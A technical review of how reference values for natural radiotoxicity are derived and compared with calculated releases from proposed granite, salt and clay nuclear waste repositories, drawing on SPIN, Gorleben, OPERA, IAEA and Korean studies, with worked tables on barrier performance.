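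Wolf and colleagues derived a reference value for dose in the same way. The German limit of 0.3 millisieverts a year is small compared with total natural exposure of 2 to 3 millisieverts, but most of that exposure comes from inhaled radon, cosmic rays and radiation from the ground. A repository would expose people mainly through food and water. They therefore counted only the natural dose from ingestion, 0.3 millisieverts a year, and took a third of it. The result, 0.1 millisieverts a year, matches the legal limit in several European countries.

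The German reference concentration is a tenth of the SPIN value. Differences in the water and the method account for a factor of about 2.6, and the safety margin and rounding account for a factor of about 3.9. The margin is not scientifically derived, so a team could defend a half or a tenth equally well.

### A reference flux for 200 square kilometres

A reference flux also depends on how much water carries the radioactivity. For SPIN, Becker and colleagues used published estimates of the mass of each element that groundwater removes from the rock every year in a temperate climate. The estimates covered an inland pluton (a large body of rock that solidified from magma underground) and crystalline rock covered by sediment. The team scaled both sets of estimates to an area of 200 square kilometres.

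| Element | Pluton (kg per year) | Rock under sediment (kg per year) | Pluton (Sv per year) | Rock under sediment (Sv per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 0.76 | 2.7 | 24 | 86 |
| Thorium | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Potassium | 4,500 | 16,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Rubidium | 38 | 140 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 26 | 93 |

The conversion from kilograms to sieverts uses the same chain coefficients as before. For example, 0.76 kilograms of uranium contains about 9.4 million Bq of uranium-238, which with its decay products has a radiotoxicity of 23 Sv. Uranium-235 and its decay products add nearly 1 Sv. The team averaged the totals for the two settings and rounded the result to 60 Sv per year.

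The value is proportional to the chosen area, so an area of 20 square kilometres would have given 6 Sv per year. At the SPIN reference concentration, carrying 60 Sv would take about three million cubic metres of water a year.

### The error at Gorleben

Wolf and colleagues wanted a flux specific to Gorleben in northern Germany, where geologists had drilled and monitored the sediments above a salt dome under study as a repository site. To calculate it, they planned to multiply the natural radiotoxicity concentration in the near-surface aquifer by the volume of water that flows through it each year.

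The flow calculation uses the dimensions in an existing model of the site, which treats the aquifer as a body of sand 820 metres wide and 45 metres thick. A fifth of its volume is pore space, and the water in the pores moves about 6.5 metres a year. Multiplying these four numbers gives a flow of 48,000 cubic metres a year.

The only concentration measurements available were for uranium, from 14 samples, and thorium, from 19. They averaged 2.12 Bq of uranium-238 and 1.35 Bq of thorium-232 per cubic metre. The concentrations of the other radionuclides in the decay chains had to be calculated.

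They began by assuming secular equilibrium in the aquifer as a whole, including the sand grains, and then worked out how much of each element would be in the water. That depends on sorption, the tendency of dissolved substances to stick to solids. The retardation factor R expresses sorption as the total amount of an element in the aquifer divided by the amount dissolved in the water. If the whole aquifer is in equilibrium, the activity of a decay product in the water follows from that of its parent:

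**Activity of product = activity of parent × R of parent ÷ R of product**

The site model used a retardation factor of 3,000 for thorium and 10 for radium. The activity of radium-228 in the water should therefore be 300 times that of thorium-232, or about 405 Bq per cubic metre. The total radiotoxicity concentration was 308 microsieverts per cubic metre, about nine tenths of it from radium-228, and the flux was 14.8 Sv per year.

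The team then compared the calculated activities with monitoring data for German groundwater. Most were similar, but the calculated values for radium-228 and radium-224 were more than ten times too high. Radium-228 in German drinking water averages only 3 Bq per cubic metre.

The likely cause was the sorption coefficient for radium, from which the retardation factor is calculated. The site model used 0.0009 cubic metres per kilogram. A separate investigation of sandy aquifers at Gorleben had found 0.002 in salt water and 0.04 in fresh water. The thorium samples all came from fresh water, and using the fresh-water value raises radium's retardation factor from 10 to about 400. If the factor for thorium stays the same, the calculated radium-228 concentration falls from 405 to about 10 Bq per cubic metre.

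Wolf and colleagues recalculated the flux as 0.33 Sv per year when they ignored sorption and assumed equilibrium within the water itself, and as 0.27 Sv per year when they used the newer sorption coefficients for fresh water. They adopted one third of these results, rounded to 0.1 Sv per year, as the reference value.

If nobody had compared the radium figures with measurements, the same margin would have given a reference value of about 5 Sv per year, fifty times the one adopted. An error in this direction is dangerous because it makes a repository look safer. The coefficient may have been harmless in its original use. Weak sorption is a cautious assumption in a model of the repository, because it lets radium from the waste reach the surface sooner. In the calculation of natural flux, however, it puts more natural radium in the water and so raises the reference value. Analysts who reuse cautious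 inputs from one calculation in the other can therefore make the safety assessment less cautious.

The agreement between 0.33 and 0.27 only modestly supports the final value, because both calculations use the same uranium and thorium samples and the same flow. An error in any of these would affect both. Wolf and colleagues described the value as highly uncertain and recommended measuring the decay products, especially radium, directly in wells. That would make most of the calculation unnecessary, but the flow would still have to come from site investigations.

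### Dutch values from a standard for aquatic life

The Dutch research programme OPERA used a different method. In *ENGAGED*, Hart and Schröder (2017) started from a proposed Dutch quality standard of 0.5 micrograms of uranium per litre of surface water. Adding the decay products in equilibrium, they obtained 8.2 microsieverts per cubic metre and rounded it to 8.

They checked their reference value against measurements of how much uranium dissolves out of Dutch soils. The average corresponded to 1.6 microsieverts per cubic metre and the 95th percentile to 9.3, so the reference value is about five times the average and close to the top of the usual Dutch range. Their list of decay products leaves out polonium-210, which accounts for almost half of the uranium-238 chain's radiotoxicity. Including it would raise the reference value to about 16.

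Hart and Schröder warn that a limit borrowed from another field may reflect policy or practicality rather than a radiological risk. Their own value is open to this criticism because the quality standard is meant to protect aquatic life from uranium's chemical toxicity, which has no bearing on how much radiation is acceptable for people. The soil data are better support, although uranium extracted from soil in a laboratory is only a proxy for uranium in groundwater.

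They calculated the flux by multiplying the 8.2 microsieverts by the area of the planned repository, 1.86 square kilometres, and by the groundwater's upward speed. A groundwater model produced fast, medium and slow routes to the surface, with fluxes of 0.23, 0.04 and 0.01 Sv per year. They chose the fastest route and rounded its flux up to 0.25 because they wanted a generally applicable value rather than a local one. This value is also the least demanding of those available, whereas Wolf and colleagues had deliberately chosen low figures.

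### Area, place and margin

Hart and Schröder also collected values from other programmes, including two from the European PAMINA project. In the table below, the fluxes per square kilometre for the Dutch value and the areas for the others come from their report or were calculated by dividing figures given there.

| Source | Concentration (microsieverts per m³) | Flux (Sv per year) | Area (km²) | Flux per km² (Sv per year) |
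|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, granite | 20 | 60 | 200 | 0.3 |
| Czech Republic, PAMINA | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Belgium, PAMINA | – | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Netherlands, OPERA | 8 | 0.25 | 1.86 | 0.13 |
| Germany, Gorleben | 2 | 0.1 | – | – |

The concentrations differ by a factor of ten, but the fluxes differ by a factor of 600, mostly because they correspond to different amounts of water. The SPIN flux corresponds to about three million cubic metres of water a year and the Gorleben flux to 48,000, a ratio of about 60. The tenfold difference in concentration accounts for the rest.

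The size of the area therefore matters more than any other choice. A repository covers a few square kilometres, but its releases may spread out before they reach the surface, which favours a larger area. However, if the release emerges in one small valley, a natural flux summed over 200 square kilometres is irrelevant to the people living there. The fairest area is probably the one that drains into the same stretch of water as the release, but an analyst can identify this area only at a real site.

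The Belgian value shows how much the source of the comparison matters. It comes from a Flemish regulation on phosphate fertiliser, which contains natural uranium. It is the amount the authorities allow farmers to spread on fields, much more than groundwater brings up from the same area in the other studies.

Analysts must also choose between local and global values. A local value reflects natural levels in the water that the release would enter, but it can make a bad location look acceptable. If the groundwater is already rich in uranium, the reference value is high and almost any repository passes, while a harmless release may fail where natural levels are very low. Hart and Schröder report that this problem has led to advice against using local values to choose between sites. Wolf and colleagues used broad values for dose and concentration and a local value for flux.

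The last choice is whether to use an average or a range. A single number is easy to compare with a result, but it suggests more precision than the data can support when the quantity varies a thousandfold. A range is more honest, but if it is wide enough, almost any release will look natural.

### The search for better natural data

The IAEA thought a lack of data was limiting the use of complementary indicators, and from 1999 to 2003 it ran a research project on natural concentrations and fluxes in nine countries. SKI's *Natural elemental concentrations and fluxes*, a study for the Swedish nuclear authorities, had a similar purpose. It showed that the published literature contained enough data to calculate fluxes for different processes and scales.

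The project's results appeared in the IAEA's *Natural activity concentrations and fluxes as indicators for the safety assessment* (2005). The participants had planned a single database but abandoned it because the national data were not comparable. Some countries had analysed individual samples in laboratories, while others had surveyed large areas from aircraft. Some reported only averages and others only ranges. There were fewer data on fluxes than on concentrations, because rates of erosion and groundwater flow are hard to measure.

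The project showed how much natural levels vary within a country. The median uranium content of major British aquifers ranged from 0.01 micrograms per litre in Devon to 5.8 in Shropshire. If the uranium is in equilibrium with its decay products, these concentrations correspond to 0.3 and about 180 microsieverts per cubic metre. The IAEA concluded that local and regional data were the most useful. A developer without a site could use data from a country with similar geology and replace them once site investigations began.

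The Finnish participants did some of the most detailed work, estimating the natural uranium flux at several depths at four possible repository sites and studying a small uranium deposit at Palmottu in south-west Finland. The deposit contains about 1,000 tonnes of uranium in fractured rock, mainly as uranium oxide, so it resembles a spent fuel repository. Groundwater there contains roughly one microgram of uranium per litre in the deep, oxygen-poor zone and more than 200 micrograms per litre closer to the surface.

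*Natural Uranium Fluxes and their Use in Repository Safety Assessment* (Read, Hellmuth and colleagues, 2002) compared these levels with the modelled well water in TILA-99, the Finnish safety assessment used in SPIN. Even if every container in the repository disappeared, the modelled well water would contain between a thousand and a million times less uranium than Palmottu's groundwater does.

Read and colleagues took this gap as evidence of a fault in the model, though a developer could present it as evidence of safety. TILA-99, like other assessments, represents uranium's chemistry with only a solubility limit and a sorption coefficient, and assumes that whatever escapes becomes increasingly dilute. At natural deposits, uranium also collects in new minerals and in peat. In one Finnish bog, the concentration was 100,000 times that in the local water. A well drilled into such an accumulation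 could give a higher dose than the model predicts.

They did not conclude that the repository would be unsafe. Their claim that the model's chemistry explains the entire gap also seems too strong, because Palmottu's ore has no bentonite around it. But the comparison shows that natural data can test an indicator's calculated value as well as supply its reference value. A very large margin between the two is a reason to check the model.

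For a fair comparison, Read and colleagues also required the natural system and the repository to be similar in size and contain similar minerals. They criticised an earlier British comparison that used the Carnmenellis Granite in Cornwall, whose volume is about 800 cubic kilometres. Water leaves a body of that size at many points, so its total flux is a poor guide to exposure at any one of them.

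### Whether natural levels are safe

All of these values rest on the assumption that natural radioactivity is safe enough to serve as a standard. SPIN stated this assumption openly. Hart and Schröder note that the NEA's 2012 report on indicators called it "somewhat problematic" because natural levels vary so much and nobody can guarantee that they are harmless.

There are good reasons to doubt that natural levels of radioactivity make good reference values. Inhaled radon, an established cause of lung cancer, gives people an average of 1.2 millisieverts a year worldwide, with a typical range that extends up to 10. In the IAEA project, the Finnish participants found groundwater that exceeded the drinking-water standard for uranium. In Sweden, the highest radon level in a drilled well was about 9,300 Bq per litre. Even with the lower dose coefficient, someone who drank 500 litres of that water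 a year would receive about 1.6 millisieverts from the radon, sixteen times the strictest limit for a repository.

Comparisons with uranium ore, such as those behind the IAEA's crossover times, are open to a similar objection. Hart and Schröder point out that the ore is itself toxic and that uranium mining residues are a recognised hazard.

The IAEA had hoped to find natural levels that health data could independently show to be safe, but no participating country reported any epidemiological data. The report mentions anecdotal evidence that people living near rich deposits, such as Poços de Caldas in Brazil, have no widespread chronic illness except where mining has disturbed the ore. This evidence is weak because only a careful study would detect a small increase in cancer. The IAEA attributed the lack of data to a shortage of health specialists in the project and thought that a later study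 might provide them.

Reference values for concentration can be justified by the dose from drinking the water, without assuming that nature is safe. The World Health Organization recommends that drinking water should give people no more than 0.1 millisieverts a year. For someone who drinks 730 litres a year, that allows about 140 microsieverts per cubic metre. The SPIN value is a seventh of this, and the others in the table are lower still. An analyst can then use the natural data to show that these values are realistic. No similar check exists for flux, because the dose depends on how much water dilutes the release, so a natural reference flux depends much more heavily on the assumption that nature is safe.

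In another defence, Becker and colleagues argued that small changes in natural radioactivity are insignificant beside the variations that already occur from place to place and over time. This is reasonable for small additions, but a repository's release adds to the natural level, so a release equal to the local average would double the radiotoxicity of the water. The argument therefore holds only with a margin like the German one. People who tolerate a natural hazard also may not accept the same amount again from an industrial facility. Comparing a new AI model with existing ones raises the same difficulty.

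### Radionuclides with no natural counterpart

Another objection is that a repository does not release the same radionuclides as nature. Iodine-129 is extremely rare in natural groundwater, and plutonium is almost absent. Comparing each radionuclide with its natural level would be useless for these, and can be alarming for others. In the IAEA project, China calculated that a disposal site for less hazardous waste would raise carbon-14 and tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) above their natural levels in surface water, but that both would stay below the World Health Organization's limits.

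Converting everything to sieverts answers part of this objection. The harm from radiation does not depend on whether its source is natural, and the dose coefficients account for iodine collecting in the thyroid and radium in bone. Iodine also moves through rock much faster than uranium, but this does not matter because the comparison concerns only what comes out.

The conversion still covers only harm from swallowing, so it understates the harm from radionuclides such as carbon-14 and caesium-135. The table uses the German conversion factors to show the approximate yearly dose if a single radionuclide made up the entire SPIN reference concentration of 20 microsieverts per cubic metre.

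| Radionuclide | Dose at the reference concentration (millisieverts per year) |
|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 0.07 |
| Radium-226 | 0.14 |
| Caesium-135 | 0.9 |
| Carbon-14 | 3.4 |

For iodine-129, the dose is below the strictest regulatory limit and half the dose from natural radium, so the SPIN value is a reasonable standard for a release that consists mainly of iodine. For carbon-14, the dose is more than ten times the German limit. Even the stricter German reference value would allow a carbon-14 dose of about 0.3 millisieverts a year, roughly equal to that limit.

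## Comparing results with reference values

The analyst divides an indicator's calculated peak by its reference value. A ratio below 1 means that the release stays below the chosen level. The ratio depends on the assumptions behind both numbers, such as how many containers fail and how much groundwater carries the natural radioactivity. Two ratios are comparable only if these assumptions match, and in published studies they often don't.

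### The four granite studies

The table shows the SPIN results for the three studies of spent fuel. The peaks come from Becker and colleagues, except for the German concentration, which is the German flux divided by the aquifer's flow. Each percentage is the peak as a share of the SPIN reference value, which is 20 microsieverts per cubic metre for concentration and 60 Sv per year for flux.

| Study | Fuel in the calculation (tonnes) | Peak concentration (microsieverts per m³) | Share of reference | Peak flux (Sv per year) | Share of reference |
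|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 6,640 | 1.6 | 8% | 1.6 | 2.7% |
| Germany | 6,250 | 0.2 | 1% | 1.6 | 2.7% |
| Finland, one container with a small hole | 2.14 | 0.0037 | 0.02% | 0.00033 | 0.0006% |

The doses also stayed below the limits, with the highest of the order of 10 microsieverts a year, about a tenth of the strictest national limit. The peak dose in the Swiss study, which dealt with glass from reprocessing, was about a hundred times lower than in the Spanish and German studies. The cumulative indicators that the team later rejected also showed wide margins. After ten million years, about a million sieverts had left the rock in the Spanish and German studies, compared with a reference total of 600 million.

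The German concentration is eight times lower than the Spanish one only because the German aquifer carries more water than the Spanish river. The wider German margin on concentration is therefore not evidence that the German containers or rock are better.

### Why the lowest values do not identify the safest site

The Finnish ratios are thousands of times smaller than the Spanish ones for flux and hundreds of times smaller for concentration, mainly because the Finnish analysts modelled a single failed container, while the Spanish analysts assumed that all 3,600 containers failed. Dividing each peak flux by the tonnes of fuel that contribute to it removes most of the gap, giving about 0.26 millisieverts per year per tonne for Germany, 0.24 for Spain and 0.15 for Finland.

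The Finnish plan has between 1,400 and 2,500 containers. If 2,500 of them had the same small hole and the release still mixed into 100,000 cubic metres of water, the concentration would reach about 9 microsieverts per cubic metre. That is almost half the SPIN reference and nearly six times the Spanish peak. This scenario is very unlikely, but it means that the low Finnish values depend on the claim that almost all the containers stay intact. A reviewer would have to judge the evidence for that claim separately.

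The Swiss dose, by contrast, is low because reprocessing separates most of the iodine from the fuel. The Swiss glass holds about 1,200 times less iodine-129 per tonne of original fuel than the Spanish waste, so caesium-135 determines the Swiss peak instead. Becker and colleagues attributed the low dose to the type of waste and the somewhat smaller inventory. Reprocessing does not destroy the iodine, so a comparison between direct disposal and reprocessing would also have to account for the separated iodine, wherever it ends up.

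### A salt repository with failed seals

Rock salt is dry and almost impermeable, and it creeps slowly until it closes any openings. If a repository in salt works as planned, no dissolved radioactive material leaves it, so there is nothing to compare with a reference value. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested the three indicators on two ways such a repository might fail. Their design had almost 7,000 canisters of spent fuel and more than 10,000 of other waste, 870 metres down in a salt dome.

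In one case, two undetected pockets of brine, each of 100 cubic metres, drain into the boreholes that hold the waste. The seals in the shaft and tunnels still work, so very little brine gets out. All three indicators stayed more than a factor of 10,000 below their reference values. When the salt closed the openings 50% faster or slower, the margin was still more than a factor of 1,000.

In the other case, the seals fail. From the start, the tunnel seals are a hundred times more permeable than planned, and the shaft seal becomes a thousand times more permeable after 50 years. About 28,000 cubic metres of brine flow in over a million years. The dose peaks at 17 microsieverts a year, about a sixth of the reference value of 100 microsieverts. The radiotoxicity concentration and flux also stay below their reference values, but come close to them between about 7,000 and 40,000 years after closure.

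Wolf and colleagues then varied when the shaft seal fails. When it failed after 25 years instead of 50, concentration and flux exceeded their reference values between about 9,000 and 30,000 years, while the dose stayed below its own. When it failed after 75 years, concentration and flux fell to about a tenth of their reference values and the dose to about a hundredth. Whether concentration and flux exceeded their reference values thousands of years later therefore depended on an assumption about the first few decades.

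The original 50-year case shows why dose and concentration lead to different conclusions. The table converts the peak doses from the two main radionuclides into concentrations, using the study's conversion factors.

| Radionuclide | Peak dose (microsieverts per year) | Share of the dose reference | Share of the concentration reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 7.9 | 8% | 78% |
| Caesium-135 | 10.4 | 10% | 18% |

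For iodine-129, the concentration reference is about ten times as strict as the dose reference. Water containing iodine-129 at the reference concentration of 2 microsieverts per cubic metre would give people about 10 microsieverts a year through drinking, food and contaminated ground together. The German reference concentration is also about a quarter of the natural level in drinking water, because the team built in a margin. A result slightly above the reference therefore does not make the water more radiotoxic than ordinary German drinking water.

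The early seal failure does not produce a dangerous dose in this model, but it shows that the repository has little room for error on the seals. That would have been harder to notice from the dose alone. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the three indicators together increase confidence in the assessment. This seems fair for the brine pockets, but for the failed seals the more useful result is the sensitivity to timing. They considered both cases very improbable but had not calculated their probabilities, which they called a decisive step in assessing results for salt.

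The concentration and flux indicators failed at the same time because they are nearly the same test here. Dividing the flux reference of 0.1 Sv per year by the aquifer's 48,000 cubic metres gives 2.1 microsieverts per cubic metre, almost exactly the concentration reference.

### A clay repository and a mismatch in the water

Wolf and colleagues also calculated the indicators for a repository in clay with about 5,350 canisters of spent fuel. They assumed that every canister fails after 2,500 years and that radionuclides then diffuse through 10 metres of bentonite and 30 metres of clay rock. Almost everything sticks to the clay or decays on the way. Carbon-14 causes a peak after about 20,000 years, and iodine-129 another after about two million years.

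All three indicators stayed far below their reference values, and their curves were close together for the first 300,000 years. After that, the dose, as a fraction of its reference value, fell to about a tenth of the other two. A becquerel of iodine-129 is about 12 times as harmful as one of carbon-14 according to the conversion factors for dose, but about 190 times as harmful according to the ingestion coefficients used for radiotoxicity. The indicators based on radiotoxicity therefore rise relative to the dose when iodine-129 replaces carbon-14 as the main contributor.

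The early agreement is weak evidence. In their summary, Wolf and colleagues treated it as confirmation because they had derived the reference values independently. But they also wrote that the similar values arose "rather by chance", which is the better reading because all three indicators come from a single calculated flux out of the clay.

The calculation also uses two different groundwater flows. To turn the flux into a concentration, the team assumed that 100,000 cubic metres of groundwater flow past each year, but the flux reference uses the Gorleben aquifer's 48,000 cubic metres. The ratio for flux is therefore always about twice the ratio for concentration, regardless of what happens in the clay. This makes no difference when the margins are this wide, but it would have decided whether the repository passed in the case of the failed salt seals.

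### The German granite study and the Finnish limits

The German study in SPIN, SPA-GRS, met the reference values for dose, concentration and flux. It failed on relative activity flux, which the team calculated using the Finnish regulator's release limits, because its total was above 1. The Spanish and Swiss totals were below 1.

Becker and colleagues correctly attributed the exceedance to the use of the Finnish limits, but the mixture of radionuclides explains it more specifically. The Finnish limit for iodine-129 is 100 million Bq a year, which has a radiotoxicity of 11 Sv. The limit for carbon-14 is 300 million Bq a year, which has a radiotoxicity of only 0.17 Sv. A flux of 1.6 Sv a year would therefore be about 15% of the limit if it were all iodine-129, and more than nine times the limit if it were all carbon-14. Most of the radiotoxicity in the German release came from iodine-129, but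 the release contained enough carbon-14 and caesium-135 to matter under the Finnish limits.

The next table shows the four comparisons for a hypothetical release of exactly 300 million Bq of carbon-14 a year into the German aquifer. The table is calculated from the SPIN data, and the release is not the one in the German study.

| Indicator | Calculated value | Reference value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
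| Radiotoxicity flux | 0.17 Sv per year | 60 Sv per year | 0.003 |
| Radiotoxicity concentration | 0.022 microsieverts per m³ | 20 microsieverts per m³ | 0.001 |
| Effective dose rate | 3.8 microsieverts per year | 300 microsieverts per year (German limit) | 0.013 |
| Relative activity flux | 300 million Bq per year | 300 million Bq per year | 1 |

The Finnish limit looks extremely strict in this table, in large part because of the volume of water assumed to dilute the release. If the same release mixed into the 100,000 cubic metres of the Finnish well scenario, people with the German diet would receive 0.3 millisieverts a year, which is the German limit. With the Spanish conversion factor, the dose would be about 0.05. The Finnish regulator did not derive its limit this way, but the example shows that the limit is reasonable for a place with little water.

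The Finnish limits also apply only after several thousand years, and before that the dose limit applies. Radionuclides start leaving the German rock soon after the containers fail at 1,000 years, so part of the carbon-14 release may come before the Finnish limits apply.

The exceedance matters because comparison with the Finnish limits drew attention to carbon-14, which hardly shows in the radiotoxicity indicators. However, the exact limits were set for another site, and exceeding them does not show that the German design is unsafe. Nobody proposed to build it in Finland, and the dose was well below the German limit.

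### One Spanish release, several reference values

The choice of reference can also reverse the result for a single indicator. The table compares the Spanish peaks, 1.6 Sv per year and 1.6 microsieverts per cubic metre, with four pairs of reference values from the previous section.

| Source of the reference values | Flux reference (Sv per year) | Ratio for flux | Concentration reference (microsieverts per m³) | Ratio for concentration |
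|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, granite | 60 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Czech Republic | 8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Netherlands | 0.25 | 6.4 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Germany | 0.1 | 16 | 2 | 0.8 |

The concentration from the Spanish release is below every reference value. Its flux is about 3% of the SPIN reference value but 16 times the Gorleben one. The SPIN value is for a large area with about three million cubic metres of water a year, and the Gorleben value is for an aquifer with 48,000. The Spanish river carries one million, so neither reference flux is suitable for it.

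One way to correct for this is to scale each reference flux to the flow of the Spanish river. The SPIN value falls from 60 to 20 Sv per year, and the Spanish ratio rises to 0.08. The Gorleben value rises from 0.1 to about 2.1 Sv per year, and the ratio falls from 16 to just under 0.8. The ratios are then the same as those for concentration, and only the tenfold difference between the reference concentrations remains.

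The ratio of 16 would matter at Gorleben itself. If 1.6 Sv of iodine-129 entered the aquifer there each year, the concentration would reach about 33 microsieverts per cubic metre. With the conversion factors that Wolf and colleagues used, people would receive about 0.17 millisieverts a year, which is more than the reference dose of 0.1 millisieverts but less than the German legal limit. A release that is acceptable in a small river would therefore be questionable in a much smaller flow of groundwater.

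The drawback of scaling a flux is that it brings the aquifer back into the indicator. In *Testing Safety and Performance Indicators for a Geological Repository in Clay*, Marivoet, Weetjens and colleagues (2010) single out the aquifers around the host rock and the biosphere as places where the uncertainty in calculated doses grows with time. A scaled flux is useful for checking whether a reference value fits the site, but it is not independent of the concentration.

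Using local data avoids borrowing a reference, but local levels can vary widely between sites and be much higher than references used elsewhere. Jo, Han and Yun (2018), in *Application of Complementary Indicators for the Performance Assessment of Disposal Facility*, derived reference levels for a Korean rock-cavern repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. They measured natural radionuclides in groundwater from three sites in Gyeongju and found between 118 and 1,000 microsieverts per cubic metre, depending on the site. The lowest figure is about six times the SPIN reference. The Spanish peak would be between 0.2% and 1.4% of these levels, compared with 80% of the German reference.

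These levels represent the Korean site better than levels in Finnish or Swiss water would, but the highest is a poor safety standard because a release that matched it, with a ratio of 1, could still be unacceptable. A person who drank 730 litres of water at that level a year would receive about 0.7 millisieverts, seven times the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water.

Jo and colleagues also measured potassium-40 in seawater, because their model calculates the concentration of the repository's radionuclides in the sea. The result was about 70 microsieverts per cubic metre. This is harder to interpret as a reference value because people don't drink seawater and would be exposed mainly through seafood, where some radionuclides build up far more than others. For a release into the sea, a calculated dose from seafood would be a more relevant comparison.

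### Checks before accepting a ratio

Most of the checks need only the study's published tables and a calculator. A reviewer should start with the calculated value:

- **How much of the waste does it include?** The German granite study counted only a quarter of the fuel, on the assumption that slow paths through the rock would hold back the rest. If all of it took the fast path, the flux would be about 6.4 Sv per year, or 11% of the SPIN reference instead of 2.7%.
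- **Does the calculation run past the peak?** The iodine peak in the clay study comes after about two million years. An assessment that stopped at one million would report a lower maximum, and the reviewer should look at whether the curve was still rising at the end.
- **Is the ratio available as a number?** Becker and colleagues described the Spanish relative flux as just below 1, on a chart that spans nine orders of magnitude. Iodine-129 dominated that release and accounts for only about 0.15, so "just below" may cover a factor of several.
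- **How far can the uncertain inputs move before the ratio passes 1?** A ratio of 0.9 may be adequate if every input is pessimistic, and a ratio of 0.1 may not be if one doubtful assumption could raise it twentyfold.

The reviewer should check the reference values just as carefully. Dividing the reference flux by the reference concentration gives an implied volume of water, which the reviewer can compare with the volume at the site. If the two volumes differ by a factor of 20, the ratio of result to reference value for flux will differ from the ratio for concentration by the same factor. The reviewer should also convert the reference concentration into a dose for the radionuclide that dominates the release, because the same reference can be strict for iodine-129 and lenient for carbon-14. If a regulator set the reference value, the reviewer can look up in the rules when it applies and which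 releases it covers.

Finally, the reviewer should find out when the team chose the reference. Published flux references differ by a factor of 600, so a team that already knows its result can usually find one the repository meets. The comparison is much better evidence if the team chose the reference before the calculation and wrote down its reasons.

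## Showing how each barrier contributes

Performance indicators track radioactive material inside the repository as it moves from one part to the next. They help show whether the container, the clay or the rock kept the release low, which a ratio below 1 does not show. Engineers need this information to improve a design, and reviewers need it to see which assumptions the result depends on.

### Dividing the repository into compartments

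To calculate performance indicators, analysts divide the repository into compartments. In SPIN, Becker and colleagues used the waste form, the waste package (the container and its contents), the buffer, the near field (the waste package and buffer together), the geosphere and the biosphere. They also treated the precipitate as a compartment. This is material that dissolves out of the waste but turns solid again inside the container because the water can hold no more of it.

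| Indicator | What it shows | Result from the granite studies |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory in a compartment | Where the material is at a given time | Most of the radiotoxicity stays in the waste form for 100,000 years |
| Flux out of a compartment | How fast material moves to the next one | In the long term, the flux out of the buffer is 10 to 100 times smaller than the flux out of the waste package |
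| Time-integrated flux | How much has crossed a boundary so far | After ten million years, about 0.1% of the uranium has started to move |
| Concentration in a compartment's water | How far dilution, spreading and decay thin the material out | Concentrations are at least a million times lower in biosphere water than in the waste package |
| Transport time | How long one radionuclide takes to cross a barrier | Iodine-129 crosses the Spanish buffer in 73 years |

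The team recommended radiotoxicity for totals and activity for following a single radionuclide.

The choice of compartments limits what the indicators can show. The clay study by Wolf and colleagues modelled the bentonite and the clay rock as one compartment. The inventories showed that this compartment held back all the technetium-99, but not which of the two clays was responsible, so someone who saw only the inventories could have credited the rock. A separate plot of concentration against distance showed that nearly all the technetium was still in the first few metres of bentonite after a million years.

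### Iodine-129 in a salt repository

Wolf and colleagues also tracked iodine-129 and technetium-99 through their salt repository, in the case with failed seals and the case with brine pockets and working seals. The table shows how much radiotoxicity crossed each boundary within a million years.

| Stage | Iodine-129, failed seals (Sv) | Iodine-129, brine pockets (Sv) | Technetium-99, failed seals (Sv) |
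|---|---|---|---|
| In the repository at closure | 1,870,000 | 1,870,000 | 5,900,000 |
| Left the waste sections | 195,000 | 314,000 | 49 |
| Left the tunnels and shaft | 1,530 | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| Left the overlying rock | 1,530 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

When the seals fail, about 90% of the iodine never leaves the waste sections, partly because the brine reaches only one of the four sections before the borehole plugs close. The tunnels hold back 99% of the rest. The overlying rock delays the iodine by several thousand years but stops none of it.

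In the brine-pocket case, 60% more iodine leaves the waste sections than in the other case, because the brine touches the waste from the start and reaches more canisters. Yet about 8,000 times less iodine leaves the tunnels. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the seals were particularly important. The comparison supports this, but the two cases also differ in where the brine comes from, so changing only the seals would test their effect more clearly.

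Technetium is much less soluble than iodine. Most of what dissolves soon precipitates, so technetium carries about 4,000 times less radiotoxicity out of the waste sections than iodine does, even though the repository starts with more technetium.

### Which radionuclides decay on the way

A barrier that only delays a radionuclide is useful if the delay is long compared with the radionuclide's half-life. To compare the two, Becker and colleagues calculated how long each radionuclide takes to cross the barrier. They held its concentration constant at the barrier's inner edge, ignored decay, and recorded when the release on the far side reached half its final rate.

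They then plotted half-life against transport time on logarithmic scales. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. Radionuclides well above the line can cross the barrier before they decay, while those well below it mostly decay first. The table gives the Spanish transport times. The last two columns are calculated from them, treating the combined transport time as a fixed delay.

| Radionuclide | Half-life (years) | Buffer (years) | Rock (years) | Half-lives in transit | Share left |
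|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 15.7 million | 73 | 8,400 | 0.0005 | 99.96% |
| Uranium-238 | 4.5 billion | 295,000 | 15 million | 0.003 | 99.8% |
| Caesium-135 | 2.3 million | 34,000 | 3.0 million | 1.3 | 40% |
| Tin-126 | 100,000 | 330,000 | 310,000 | 6.4 | 1.2% |
| Carbon-14 | 5,700 | 100 | 39,000 | 6.8 | 0.9% |
| Technetium-99 | 213,000 | 58,000 | 3.0 million | 15 | 0.004% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 | 1.4 million | 30 million | 1,300 | Practically none |

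The same radionuclide can mostly decay within the barriers at one site and mostly survive them at another. In the German granite study, carbon-14 takes about 4,900 years to cross the buffer and the rock. This is less than one half-life, so more than half of it would survive, which helps explain why carbon-14 produced the peak dose in the German study while iodine-129 dominated the release in the Spanish one.

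For soluble radionuclides, the fixed-delay estimate works fairly well. It predicts that 89% of the caesium-135 in the Swiss study would survive, and the full model released 94% within ten million years. For tin-126 in the Spanish study, it predicts 1.2%, but the model released only 2.6 millionths of the initial amount. (Becker and colleagues print 6.6 millionths, but their own figures give 2.6.)

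The estimate is thousands of times too high for tin because it leaves out the time tin spends in the fuel and the precipitate. The transport time also shows when the release reaches half its final rate, but not how large that rate is. In the Spanish study, only 0.06 litres of water a year flow past each container, so the water carries away very little tin.

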